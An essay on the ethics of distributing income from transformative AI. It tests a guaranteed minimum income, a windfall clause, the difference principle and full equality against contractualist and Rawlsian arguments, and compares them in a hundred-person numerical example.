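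AI systems might one day have claims too. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, start from Rawls's later view that a full member of society needs only two capacities, a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue a conception of the good. They argue that neither requires sentience, so a machine that feels nothing could in principle be a person. They don't think any current system qualifies. If future systems did, every plan in the hundred-person example would give them none of the income they had helped to earn.

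Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a small share could be unfair even to a being without feelings, because what people owe each other goes well beyond pleasure and pain. They add that it would be unfair to demand that a machine prove its sentience, since no human can prove their own to a determined sceptic. A non-sentient person could also use resources to pursue its aims. But Scanlon's test compares how people's lives would go, and it is hard to say how bad a thwarted aim is for something that feels nothing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar concede that humans have little grasp of what an artificial person could reasonably reject.

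Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also doubt that Rawls's principles would fit a society of humans and artificial persons. Rawls thought that people need principles of justice when they have roughly equal powers and face moderate scarcity, so that nobody can dominate the rest and cooperation is worthwhile. A system that can copy itself and run indefinitely on electricity might not need anyone's cooperation. Such systems might also be impossible to count. If each person received an equal share, a system could multiply its income by duplicating itself. Pairwise comparison is less affected by copying, because a thousand copies with the same complaint have no stronger complaint than one. They tentatively favour new principles, but leave open what those would be.

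### Judging a risk before or after

Anyone AI could kill may have a complaint against building it. An *ex ante* contractualist judges such complaints by each person's prospects beforehand, so a one-in-a-thousand risk of death gives someone a complaint a thousandth as strong as certain death would. An *ex post* contractualist judges them by the expected outcome. If somebody will almost certainly die, that person's complaint counts in full, even though nobody yet knows who it will be.

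Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defended the ex ante view with a case about vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about a thousand would die. An ex post contractualist has to choose the paralysing vaccine, because dying is worse than losing the use of a leg. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains Frick's answer by considering one child, Ann. If full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the paralysing vaccine is worth 8 to her and the risky one 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the risky vaccine, and the same is true for every other child. Scanlon originally held an ex post view but later changed his position, crediting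 an early version of Frick's article.

Rüger is not persuaded, and imagines a villain who holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. You can let him shoot at one weak box, which would kill the hostage inside, or at the 25 strong ones, where flying glass would lower each hostage's welfare from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists of both kinds would spare her. If the boxes are opaque, so that nobody knows who is in the weak one, each hostage's expected welfare is 9.62 if the villain shoots the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots the others. An ex ante contractualist must then let one hostage die to save the rest from a fairly minor injury. Rüger doesn't see why hiding who is in the weak box should make that difference.

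The same oddity could affect AI policy. Translators can already see that AI threatens their trade, while workers in other fields may each face a small, equal chance of losing theirs. An ex ante contractualist would say that a translator who is bound to be ruined has a much stronger complaint than any one worker in those other fields, even if just as many of those workers ended up ruined.

The ex post view also has a problem, because almost everything people do puts somebody at risk. Fried (2015) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that principles that forbid adding up losses would rule out all action if applied to ordinary risks. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the resulting dilemma. Ex post objections make most public policy hard to justify, but if only prospects count, it is unclear how contractualism differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

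Endörfer thinks compensation makes the ex post view defensible. In one example, Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm to debris from a plane. His lifetime risk was one in a million, but ten million people live under flight paths, so the airlines could foresee that someone would suffer such an injury. They could pay $500,000 to each person they injure, or 50 cents to everyone at risk and nothing afterwards. Both schemes have an expected value of 50 cents per person, so a risk-neutral ex ante contractualist has no reason to prefer one to the other. Yet it would be callous to tell Jeb that he has already received his 50 cents. An ex post contractualist can insist on the $500,000, and can permit flying once the airlines agree to pay it.

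This doesn't work for death, but it works fairly well for unemployment, since a government can replace much of a displaced worker's income after the job is gone.

Some positions fall in between. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting a complaint only for objective chance, not for ignorance. That could matter a great deal for AI, because estimates of the danger largely express ignorance about whether safety methods work. If those methods are in fact going to fail, the objective chance of harm may be so high that complaints would be discounted very little.

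Bostrom and colleagues argue that people who bear the risk should share in the benefits. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would share the danger from superintelligent machines, so fairness requires giving her a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. They call the general idea the Risk Compensation Principle, and think it especially important where nobody could pay full compensation later, for instance because the victim would be dead. They also warn that charging innovators for every risk, without crediting them for the benefits to others, would discourage useful work.

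This argument includes more people than Gilabert's, because AI could also kill people who are not destitute, such as a comfortable Swiss pensioner. Bostrom and colleagues don't say how large a commensurate share would be.

### How much risk a worker would accept

The hundred-person example gives a rough way to find out. Suppose that a person with income $y$, in thousands of dollars, has welfare

$$u(y) = 5 + \ln\left(\frac{y}{40}\right)$$

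and that death counts as 0. A worker without AI then has a welfare of 5, and life would be no better than death at about $270 a year. Suppose also that AI brings a single risk of death, $p$, that there is no such risk without it, and that survivors certainly receive what the plan promises. A worker who cares only about expected welfare accepts the risk as long as $(1-p)\,u(y)$ is at least 5, so the most they would accept is

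$$p^{*} = 1 - \frac{5}{u(y)}$$

The minimum income gives a worker $60,000 and a welfare of 5.405, so $p^{*}$ is 7.5%. The same calculation for everyone in the example, with each person's own no-AI welfare in place of the 5, gives these limits:

| Arrangement | Worker | Affluent person | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unshared AI | none | 14% | 34% |
| Minimum income | 7.5% | 14% | 34% |
| Windfall clause | 32% | 14% | 30% |
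| Difference principle | 34% | 16% | 24% |
| Full equality | 34% | 12% | none |

Unshared AI halves a worker's pay, so a worker would accept no risk of death for it, while the owner would accept a one-in-three chance. In that case, the person most likely to control the technology is also the most willing to take the risk. Under the windfall clause and the difference principle, the affluent are the most cautious, because they already live well without AI and gain proportionally less from it. The highest risk that everyone would accept is 16% under the difference principle, 14% under the windfall clause and 7.5% under the minimum income.

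The formula also gives a commensurate share, meaning the income that would leave a worker no worse off in prospect than without AI. That income is about $42,100 if the risk of death is 1%, $69,700 if it is 10%, $140,000 if it is 20% and $487,000 if it is one in three. The minimum income would therefore more than cover a 1% risk but not a 10% one.

These limits are high largely because of the logarithm. The economist Charles Jones found something similar in a model where society chooses how long to use a dangerous AI. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, the model has a 1% chance of extinction each year, and people with logarithmic preferences would accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone for a 50-fold rise in consumption. Jones also found that people become far more cautious when $\eta$, the rate at which extra income loses value, is 2 or more.

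The worker's limits change in the same way. If welfare is $6 - 40/y$, an extra dollar is worth the same as before to someone on $40,000, but its value falls faster as income rises above that. The worker would then accept a risk of about 6% for the minimum income, 15% for the windfall clause and 16% for the difference principle. Since welfare can never reach 6, no payment could justify a risk above one in six.

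Other assumptions matter as much. The calculation leaves out longer lives, and according to Markus Academy (2023), a lecture series that hosted Jones, the planner in the model becomes much more willing to take the risk if AI might improve life expectancy. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, similarly finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting for people now alive, who will all die eventually without superintelligence. By contrast, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that with $\eta$ at 1.5 and growth of 30% a year, society should never develop transformative AI if the danger continues and rises with consumption.

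The risk a worker would accept also depends on how much they trust the owner to honour the windfall clause. If they think there is only an even chance of that, and expect the gains from AI to go unshared otherwise, the highest risk they would accept falls from 32% to 14%. If they put the chance below 23%, they would refuse any risk.

### Why this is not consent

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. But surgeons ask for the patient's consent first, and nobody has asked real workers for theirs. The calculation shows only what a hypothetical worker with a particular welfare formula would choose. Real people also differ in their attitudes to risk. Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, argues that some people could therefore reasonably reject any single risk threshold,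 and that contractualists should take these individual attitudes into account.

A worker's willingness to accept a risk also depends on the alternatives. Someone who would take a 7% risk for the minimum income, when the only alternative is no AI, has not agreed that the terms are fair. They might object that the owner could pay more for the same risk, or that slower development could bring similar benefits with less danger. Endörfer cites a principle of Yunmeng Cai's that supports the second objection: people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit is available with less risk.

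The formula also makes life more valuable the richer someone is, which a contractualist should not accept. It counts the owner's death without AI as a loss of 8.2 units and a worker's as a loss of 5. It also implies that a very poor person would need a smaller proportional raise than a rich one to accept the same danger. This is a reason to use the figures to compare plans for one person, and not to decide whose life matters more.

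An ex post contractualist would object to the whole exercise. A worker who dies loses all 5 units and, unlike Jeb, can't be compensated. If society gives up AI, and the windfall clause with it, another worker loses 2.3 units and the owner loses 3.6. On this view, the worker who dies has the strongest complaint, so AI should not go ahead if somebody's death is foreseeable, however small each person's risk was.

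The ex post objection then depends on what "foreseeable" means. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable if the probability that at least one person will suffer it is close to one, and allows that an ex post contractualist might discount less likely harms. Suppose that AI exposes each of the hundred people to a separate 7.5% risk of death. Seven or eight of them will probably die, and it is more than 99.9% certain that at least one will, so the objection applies in full. Now suppose there is a 7.5% chance of a single catastrophe that kills all hundred. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same, but there is a 92.5% chance that nobody dies, so on this definition no death is foreseeable. It is hard to believe that the risk of extinction is easier to justify than the risk of scattered deaths. An ex post contractualist could avoid that result by lowering the threshold, but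 would then have to explain why driving and flying are still permissible.

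## Testing a guaranteed minimum income

A guaranteed minimum income is easy to defend when the alternative is sharing nothing. In the hundred-person example, a floor of $60,000 triples each worker's income and costs the owner $3.2 million a year, or 4.8% of what the owner would have if the gains from AI were not shared. On the logarithmic measure, a worker's complaint against going without the floor is 1.10, and the owner's complaint against paying for it is 0.05.

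The owner might object on principle instead. Robert Nozick held that people have a right to whatever they make, so on his view a tax to pay for the floor would take the owner's property. But Waldron (2011), in *Socioeconomic Rights and Theories of Justice*, points out that Nozick never claimed that real fortunes were legitimate. Nozick thought that violence, fraud and expropriation lay behind most American property, and that nobody could use his theory to condemn a particular scheme of transfers without first working out what remedy those injustices required. A more modest objection is that small demands could keep coming without end. Gilabert notes that Scanlon's principle of aid allows for this by taking into account what a person has already given. The owner could therefore refuse an unlimited series of levies, but would still have to accept a single charge of 4.8%.

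The 19 affluent people pay nothing in the example, and the guaranteed minimum income protects them too. If AI took over a doctor's work, the doctor's income would fall from $600,000 to $60,000 instead of $20,000.

People who work may object to supporting people who could work but don't. Waldron notes that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives people a right to security if they lose their livelihood through circumstances beyond their control, while the later covenant on economic and social rights gives everyone a right to an adequate standard of living without that condition. The condition makes more sense when jobs are plentiful. If AI does most of the work, officials will find it hard to tell people who won't work from people nobody would hire.

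### Insurance that people would have bought

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined people starting with equal resources and deciding how much insurance to buy against bad luck, such as illness or unemployment. In Waldron's summary, people who never had the chance to buy fair insurance should get what it would have paid them. Parr (2022), in *Automation, Unemployment, and Insurance*, applies this idea to workers replaced by machines. An advantage of the approach is that the government doesn't have to decide how valuable work is, because it relies on people's own attitudes to risk. Parr concludes that cash benefits are not enough, because people would also want insurance that helped them retrain and find new work.

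People would not necessarily choose a floor, however. Suppose AI gives someone a 30% chance of ending up on $20,000 and a 70% chance of $60,000. At a fair price, each dollar of cover costs 30 cents, and a person with logarithmic welfare buys enough to have $48,000 either way, which equalizes the two outcomes rather than just setting a floor. If each dollar of cover instead costs 40 cents, because the scheme is expensive to run and some insured people stop looking for work, the same person buys less and ends up with about $33,000 if AI takes their job and $51,300 if it doesn't. So the insurance argument supports a floor because full cover is wasteful, and the right level depends on how much the cover reduces output.

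AI also differs from the risks that ordinary insurers handle. A fire insurer can pay its claims because only a few houses burn each year, but in the hundred-person example all 80 workers lose half their pay at once. If they insured only one another, there would be nothing to pay out. The pool has to include the person who gains, so people must agree to the imagined contract before anyone knows who will own the AI. People choosing at that point would want much more than $60,000, since the minimum income scores far below the difference principle on Harsanyi's average.

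### Waldron's case for a floor and Rawls's reply

Rawls held that people behind the veil of ignorance should agree only to principles they could keep to even if they turned out to be among the worst off. He called the difficulty of doing so the strains of commitment, the subject of Waldron's *The strains of commitment* (2015). In *John Rawls and the Social Minimum* (1986), Waldron argued that this idea supports a floor better than it supports the difference principle. Nobody can rely on desperate people to respect the rules that keep them desperate, so people behind the veil would rule out desperate need. But a person with a decent life can keep the agreement even if another arrangement would have given them more. People behind the veil could therefore set the floor at the level where everyone can honestly promise to cooperate. According to *Rawls and a social minimum*, teaching notes from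 Pomona College, Waldron objects that Rawls never explained why avoiding the strains requires a minimum as high as the difference principle would set.

In the 2011 article, Waldron adds that the reasons for giving priority to the worst off may fade as they get richer. Putting them first makes sense if they lack food or shelter, but it seems odd if everyone lives in great luxury and they merely have the least of it. People behind the veil don't know how rich their society will be, but they could adopt a rule that puts the worst off first as long as they are below some level of deprivation. Above that level, other aims may count too, as could happen if transformative AI made everyone rich.

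Rawls replied in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001) that people can fail to keep their commitment in two ways. They may become resentful and ready to use violence, which a floor that covers basic needs can prevent. Or they may withdraw, coming to see the principles of their society as other people's and taking no real part in its public life. Rawls thought a floor would not prevent withdrawal, because people also need to see that inequalities work to their benefit, which he called reciprocity. He needed this argument because a sufficiently high floor also guards against disaster. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* notes, he had come to accept that the rule of guarding against the worst outcome can't justify the difference principle by itself.

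The worry that people will withdraw from public life is serious in the case of AI. A worker who receives $60,000 a year, mostly from a tax on machines that have made their labour nearly worthless, might be comfortable and still feel that the economy belongs to other people. Rawls offered no evidence about how common this would be. Many retired people live on transfers and still take part in public life, though most can say they have already contributed.

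Otsuka thinks Rawls's argument from reciprocity fails as stated. Rawls started from an equal division of income, imagined lowering taxes step by step, and said that reciprocity requires stopping when the worst off no longer gain. Otsuka objects that one could instead jump from equality straight to the arrangement with the highest average income above a floor. In Rawls's diagram, both rich and poor would be better off there than under equality. Moving from that arrangement to the difference principle would also involve a trade-off, because it would make the rich worse off for the sake of the poor. If reciprocity only means that everyone gains compared with equality, both the income floor arrangement and the difference principle satisfy it.

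But the $60,000 floor fails even this weaker test. In the hundred-person example, each worker would have $500,000 under full equality, $440,000 more than the minimum income provides. The floor would have to reach $500,000 before everyone gained compared with equality. An owner could avoid this result by comparing the floor with the $40,000 each worker has in a world without AI. Rawls rejected such baselines for the same reason he rejected bargaining from a no-deal point.

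It's also unclear what reciprocity requires if AI does nearly all the work. Rawls was thinking of people who produce things together, and an owner might say that workers no longer contribute much. The workers could answer that their writing helped train the models, and that the owner's property is secure only because workers obey the law. The second answer is more durable because it would still apply to someone born after the training was finished.

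### What groups choose behind a veil

In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) tested which rule for distributing income real people would choose. They ran experiments with groups of five students in Manitoba, Maryland and Florida, and Polish researchers repeated them in Warsaw. The students learned about four rules: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average income, maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum income, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. A group that preferred a guaranteed minimum also had to set its level.

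The groups talked for about 25 minutes on average and usually had to agree unanimously, by secret ballot. In the basic version, the experimenters then picked an income distribution that fitted the group's rule and assigned each student a place in it at random. If a group couldn't agree, the experimenters picked a distribution without regard to any rule. To see whether the details mattered, they also tried making the lowest incomes lower, presenting the payments as losses from a $40 credit, and removing every mention of justice. In other versions, students earned their incomes by correcting spelling mistakes in difficult sociology texts, and chose a rule before they knew what the task would be.

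Of the 81 groups that chose a rule, 78% chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing a minimum income. Ten groups chose to maximise the average with no floor, and only one chose to maximise the lowest income, as the difference principle requires. Seven groups failed to reach a unanimous decision, all of them in Poland, where the researchers had asked for a vote after five minutes.

The students mostly wanted to prevent serious poverty without weakening the incentive to work or limiting how much anyone could earn. One wanted everyone to have "the basic things" and added, "After that I don't really care." The average floor at the three North American universities was between about $10,000 and $11,300 a year, close to a hypothetical poverty line of $10,000. In Warsaw it was almost $20,000.

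*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help the members of a group. The assistant could either maximise the group's total or give priority to whoever was worst off. People who didn't know their own position chose to help the worst off more often than people who did. They were also more likely to stand by their choice after learning their position, even when changing it would have benefited them. These results are compatible with Frohlich and Oppenheimer's, because participants were not offered the option that most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups preferred, which was to maximise the total while guaranteeing everyone a minimum.

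These experiments are some evidence that reasonable people can accept a floor. If the difference principle were the only acceptable one, it would be surprising that just one of the 81 groups chose it. But the experiments don't show that nobody could reasonably reject a floor. The students risked only a few dollars, and Frohlich and Oppenheimer acknowledge that no wording could turn such payments into lifetime incomes. We also can't learn much from a choice behind a veil about the complaint of the person who ends up at the bottom, for the reason Otsuka gave in the case of the disabled child.

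The students' rule, which picks the highest average income above a floor, would also work badly in a society as unequal as the hundred-person example. Average income is $800,000 under the minimum income and $700,000 under the difference principle, so a group that required only a $60,000 floor would have to choose the minimum income. Yet 80 of the 100 people would then receive exactly $60,000, because the owner receives about 80% of all income. The rule is attractive only when most people can expect an income near the average.

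### Inequality above the floor

A worker might accept that $60,000 is enough to live on but still object that nothing limits what the owner can have. The owner's income is 25 times a worker's without AI and more than 1,000 times a worker's with the minimum income. The owner could reply that envy is not a good reason to reject a plan, and that a worker on $60,000 has 50% more than they would have without AI.

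That reply leaves out things that AI can't make more of, such as land in a popular city or places at a famous school. How much of these a person can buy depends on their share of total income. The 80 workers together have 40% of all income without AI but only 6% with the minimum income. If everyone spends the same fraction of their income on such things, the workers' share of them falls by 85%, even though their pay has gone up. A worker might be able to afford much better medicine and entertainment but no longer a home near their family.

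Another objection that doesn't depend on envy is that the inequality threatens the minimum income itself. An owner with 80% of a society's income could spend heavily to persuade the government to lower the payment, and workers couldn't respond by going on strike.

Suppose the floor rises to $400,000 and output stays the same. The workers again have 40% of total income, so they can compete for scarce things about as well as they could without AI. The owner has $36.6 million, which is still about 92 times a worker's income and 46% of total income. The higher floor therefore removes the complaint about housing but only weakens the complaint about political power. Raising the floor further would weaken that complaint only slowly. Limits on political spending, or wider ownership of the machines, would address it more directly.

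### How high the floor should be

The right level for a guaranteed minimum income depends on its purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Minimum* describes the aim as enabling people to lead a minimally decent life in their society, which leaves open what counts as decent. The table shows what five standards would require in the hundred-person example, assuming total income stays at $80 million.

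| Standard for the floor | Floor per worker | Cost to the owner | Share of the owner's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore pay to its level without AI | $40,000 | $1.6 million | 2.4% |
| Raise pay 50% above that level | $60,000 | $3.2 million | 4.8% |
| Beat the difference principle in a pairwise comparison | $118,000 | $7.8 million | 12% |
| Keep workers at half the average income, as without AI | $400,000 | $30.4 million | 45% |
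| Match full equality | $500,000 | $38.4 million | 57% |

The third row uses logarithmic welfare. A worker's complaint about missing out on the difference principle is stronger than the owner's complaint against it until the floor reaches $118,000. This figure is very sensitive to the welfare measure. If η, the rate at which extra income loses value, is 1.5 instead of 1, the floor has to reach about $477,000 before the owner's complaint is stronger. The logarithm seems to overstate the owner's complaint, so $118,000 is probably too low.

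A floor fixed in dollars also falls behind as the economy grows. The $60,000 floor starts at 7.5% of average income. If output grows by 5% a year for twenty years, it drops to 2.8%. It also becomes cheaper for the owner to provide, so the excuse for keeping it low gets weaker just as the workers fall further behind. Tying the floor to average income prevents this, but then a recession could push it below what people need to live. A government could avoid both problems by paying whichever is larger:

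$$F = \max\left(N,\ \varphi \bar{y}\right)$$

where $N$ is the cost of basic needs, $\bar{y}$ is average income and $\varphi$ is a fixed fraction. Two of the groups in Maryland had a similar idea, and set their floor as a function of average income instead of a dollar amount. Setting $\varphi$ at 0.5 would give the $400,000 floor in the table. The scheme would need reserves for bad years, since the floor would stop falling when incomes did.

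### Whether AI profits could pay for it

Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, models a payment of $12,000 a year to every American adult, at a cost of about 11% of gross domestic product (GDP). The money comes entirely from AI profits, and the payment grows with GDP. In the model, machines do 42% of tasks and no new jobs appear. The public collects 14.5% of AI profits, which is close to the effective US corporate tax rate, and running costs take about 60% of AI's gross income. The question is how productive AI would have to be, compared with earlier automation, to fund the payment. With a little rearranging, the threshold is

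$$\gamma^{*} = \left(\frac{b}{\Theta\,(1-c)\,R_1}\right)^{\sigma}$$

where $b$ is the cost of the payment as a share of GDP, $\Theta$ is the public's share of profits and $c$ is the share lost to running costs. $R_1$ is the share of GDP that goes to the machines' owners before AI improves on earlier automation, which works out at about 14% on Nayebi's figures. The exponent $\sigma$, set at 0.66, measures how easily some tasks can substitute for others.

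By this calculation, AI must be five to six times as productive as earlier automation to fund the income. Starting from 2025, it would reach that threshold by about 2028 if its productivity doubled every year, and by about 2052 if it doubled every ten years. Raising the public's share of profits to a third would lower the threshold to about three times. A monopoly would also lower it by increasing profits, but the extra profits would come from higher prices, which the people receiving the income would have to pay.

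These thresholds are impossible because they require AI's gross income to exceed the whole of GDP. At the threshold, the formula gives the machines' owners about 190% of GDP. On Nayebi's figures, the public gets 14.5% of the 40% left after running costs, or 5.8% of AI's gross income. The payment therefore can't exceed 5.8% of GDP, about half the cost of the guaranteed income. Lowering running costs from 60% to 50% of AI's gross income would raise the maximum payment to only 7% of GDP.

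The model also represents better AI in an odd way. It treats tasks as complements, so making machines more productive in the usual way would reduce their owners' share of income, as spending shifted to the work that people still do. Nayebi instead increases the weight of automated tasks in the economy. This raises the owners' share but lowers total output for any given number of machines and workers, whereas more capable AI should increase output.

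The largest basic income that AI profits can pay for, as a share of GDP, is the share of GDP that AI earns, times the fraction of those earnings left after running costs, times the public's share of the profits. If running costs take 60% of AI's earnings and AI earns 84% of GDP, as the owner does in the hundred-person example, the public needs about a third of the profits to pay for a basic income costing 11% of GDP. If AI earns only half of GDP, with the same running costs, the public needs 55% of the profits. Today's corporate tax rate would raise far too little in either case.

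Paying everyone also costs more than topping up low incomes. In the example, giving $40,000 to all hundred people would cost $4 million, while bringing only the workers up to $60,000 would cost $3.2 million. But with a top-up, a worker below the floor who earns an extra dollar loses a dollar of support. The $12,000 payment avoids that problem but is too small, because it would bring the workers in the example to $32,000, which is less than they earned before AI.

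### When a floor passes

A guaranteed minimum income of $60,000 is better than sharing nothing, but it fails the fairness test once a government could pay much more without reducing output. A worker can then point to a plan that would greatly improve their life without taking anything the owner urgently needs. The guarantee is easiest to justify early, while AI's gains are still small or hard to tax.

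A guaranteed minimum income would be acceptable as a permanent arrangement only if it were close to half of average income and rose with it. Workers would also need some protection against an owner using political influence to cut it, and a secure source of funding that did not depend on the owner's goodwill each year. People abroad whom AI made destitute would need a guaranteed minimum of their own, even if it were lower, because their complaints would otherwise be stronger than any worker's.

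Even then, Waldron and Otsuka would probably disagree. A worker with $400,000 has no unmet basic needs, so on Waldron's view there is much less reason to put the worst off first. On Otsuka's view, the owner still has no good claim to income that leaves each worker $150,000 worse off than under the difference principle. Otsuka's view is more convincing if the difference principle is achievable, but its advantage for workers depends on how far heavier taxes would reduce output. If total income fell to $50 million instead of $70 million, and everyone's share fell in proportion, each worker would get about $393,000 under the difference principle, which is less than the $400,000 floor.

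## Testing full equality

Full equality could mean equal incomes overall, or only equal shares of what AI adds to income. Equal shares of the gains would preserve the income differences that existed before AI, so a worker in the hundred-person example would still have $960,000 a year less than the owner.

The results depend on how much people keep producing. The table gives incomes in thousands of dollars a year if output is $50 million, as assumed so far for full equality, or $80 million, as it would be if equality didn't reduce output.

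| Plan | Total | Each worker | Each affluent person | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 50,000 | 460 | 620 | 1,420 |
| Equal incomes | 50,000 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Equal gains | 80,000 | 760 | 920 | 1,720 |
| Equal incomes | 80,000 | 800 | 800 | 800 |

At the lower output, even the workers would prefer the difference principle, which gives them $550,000. They would get more from equal incomes only if total income stayed above $55 million, and from equal gains only if it stayed above $59 million.

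### Making everyone poorer

Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, distinguishes two reasons for wanting equality. Telic egalitarians think it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. Deontic egalitarians object to inequality only when it involves injustice, for instance when someone denies people a share they have a right to. The telic view faces what Parfit calls the levelling-down objection. If a disaster reduced better-off people to the level of everyone else and helped nobody, telic egalitarians would have to call the result an improvement in one way. They would have to say the same about blinding everyone who can see.

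Most telic egalitarians also care how well off people are, so they can agree that blinding people would make things worse overall. Parfit (2012) does not think this answers the objection, because a moral theory should also be right about which facts make an outcome better or worse. Other philosophers disagree, and *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* argues that egalitarians can resist the objection.

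A contractualist can reject both forms of equality without settling that dispute, as long as income is all that matters. At the lower output, everyone would have more under the difference principle than under either form of equality, so a worker has a complaint against equality and nobody has a complaint against the difference principle.

Full equality might not be levelling down. Under the difference principle, the owner has 23 times a worker's income. Parfit mentions that inequality can put some people in the power of others, which gives people a reason to object to it even if it isn't bad in itself. A worker might gladly give up $50,000 a year to escape that power, and full equality would then make the worker's life better on the whole.

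### Incentives when machines do the work

The usual explanation for the lost output is that people work less when they can't keep what they earn. Desmarais-Tremblay (2026), in *Incentives and taxation in Rawls's institutional theory of justice*, finds that Rawls was concerned throughout his life to preserve market incentives. Nobody knows how large those incentives have to be. *Partial Equality* cites figures for 1988, when top executives earned 6.5 times as much as production workers in West Germany and 17.5 times as much in the United States. Both economies were productive. (G. A. Cohen questioned whether just people would demand such incentives at all, a criticism that Lloyd, in *Reciprocity, Self-Interest, and Citizen Virtue in Justice as Fairness*, rejects.)

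If machines did all the work, human effort would no longer affect output. Rawls's difference principle would then require equal incomes, because paying one person more could not raise anyone else's income. With total income fixed at $80 million, no division would give the worst-off person more than the $800,000 each person would get from an equal split.

But someone would still have to pay for the machines. In Growiec and colleagues' model, output keeps rising only if people save and invest in more chips and robots. Suppose the society has to reinvest 30% of its $80 million. If the gains from AI weren't shared, the owner could invest the whole $24 million alone. With equal incomes, each person would have to set aside $240,000, leaving $560,000 to live on. Workers would still have slightly more than they receive under the difference principle, but only if everyone saved.

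Taxes can also discourage investment, though a tax below 100% may do less harm than expected. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms deciding how much work to automate and finds that a proportional tax on profits doesn't change their decisions. If one option earns $12 million and another earns $10 million, a 90% tax leaves the firm with $1.2 million or $1 million, so it still chooses the first. With a 100% tax, the firm keeps nothing from either option, so it has no financial reason to choose either.

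That result is about how firms use a technology that already exists. Developing a new one means spending money before anyone knows whether it will work. Suppose a project costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of earning $10 million, so its expected earnings are $2 million. A 90% tax would cut the investor's expected earnings to $200,000, and nobody would invest the $1 million. If the government also paid 90% of the cost, whether or not the project succeeded, the investor would risk $100,000 for an expected $200,000, and the project would again be worth funding.

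Full equality would leave the investor nothing, so the public would have to pay the entire cost. Each person would pay $10,000, a quarter of a worker's yearly pay before AI, with an 80% chance of losing it. Workers could reasonably prefer to let a rich investor take that risk in return for some of the gains. As long as AI depends on expensive gambles like this one, some inequality is in the workers' interest.

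Wages also matter while people still have work to do. Suppose the government lets the owner keep $1 million and divides the other $66 million equally, without changing anyone's pay. Each person receives $660,000. Workers would have $680,000, but affluent people would have $1.26 million, because AI has already raised their pay from $200,000 to $600,000. Sharing *all* the gains equally would mean taxing that increase too, which could discourage people from doing work that machines can't yet do. A similar choice arises in Jackson and Kanik's model, where leaving nobody worse off requires taxing the workers who build AI as well as profits.

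Equality might also be hard to maintain. Trammell and Patel expect that, once capital can replace labour, whichever of the richest people save the most, or their heirs, will eventually own almost everything unless governments tax capital. Equal payments alone would not prevent large gaps. The Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a scenario in which everyone receives $50,000 a year and investments grow a thousandfold in a year. Someone who invests half of the first payment has $25 million at the start of the second year, while a friend who spent everything has only the next $50,000. The friend has a weak complaint, because they could have saved too. Someone born centuries later would have a stronger complaint, because they never had the chance to invest at the beginning.

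### What the owner deserves

The owner could object that equality takes away what they worked for and risked money on. Parfit sets out the possible grounds for this objection, starting with the weakest. If manna falls from the sky onto one person's land, that person did nothing to deserve it. If everyone farms equally hard but some fields are more fertile, the difference in harvests is still luck. Inborn talent is luck too, although people have to develop it. Even the capacity for hard work may be partly inborn. That leaves the choice to make an effort, and most egalitarians accept inequalities that result from people's choices.

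A fortune made in AI depends on luck as well as effort. A talented founder born thirty years earlier would not have had fast enough chips. The fortune also depends on publicly funded research and other people's writing. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes an established pattern of "public risk, private reward" in medicine, where many valuable drugs began with public grants. It predicts that AI will widen the imbalance, partly because the necessary computing power is expensive.

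Effort and risk still justify some extra income, but perhaps not an unlimited amount. Parfit notes that extra pay for long or unpleasant hours may only compensate people for them, in which case it creates no real inequality. Suppose the owner deserves $2 million for each of ten exhausting years. The owner would earn that $20 million in less than four months if the gains from AI went unshared. Suppose the owner also staked $10 million on a one-in-ten chance of success. A fair bet would pay $100 million once, or about eighteen months of the extra income that AI brings the owner. An early investor could reply that success looked much less likely at the time. At odds of one in a thousand, a fair bet would pay $10 billion, or about 150 years of that extra income.

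Scanlon (2019), in *Precis of why does inequality matter?*, thinks that no idea of what people deserve independent of institutions can justify or limit economic inequality. Institutions that produce inequality need to benefit even the people who end up with less. A developer can therefore claim whatever reward the rules promised, provided that everyone had good reason to accept those rules. OpenAI's early structure, which capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment, was one attempt to promise a large but limited reward.

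On this view, laws that let the owner keep everything are hard to defend in the example, since they leave each worker with half their pre-AI earnings. A libertarian might accept this but object to full equality. Mises Wire argues against Scanlon that people can't reasonably reject being excluded from some valuable holdings if the exclusion makes nobody worse off. If "worse off" means worse off than without AI, a $40,000 floor would satisfy this condition, but Scanlon's test also depends on what else the society could have done.

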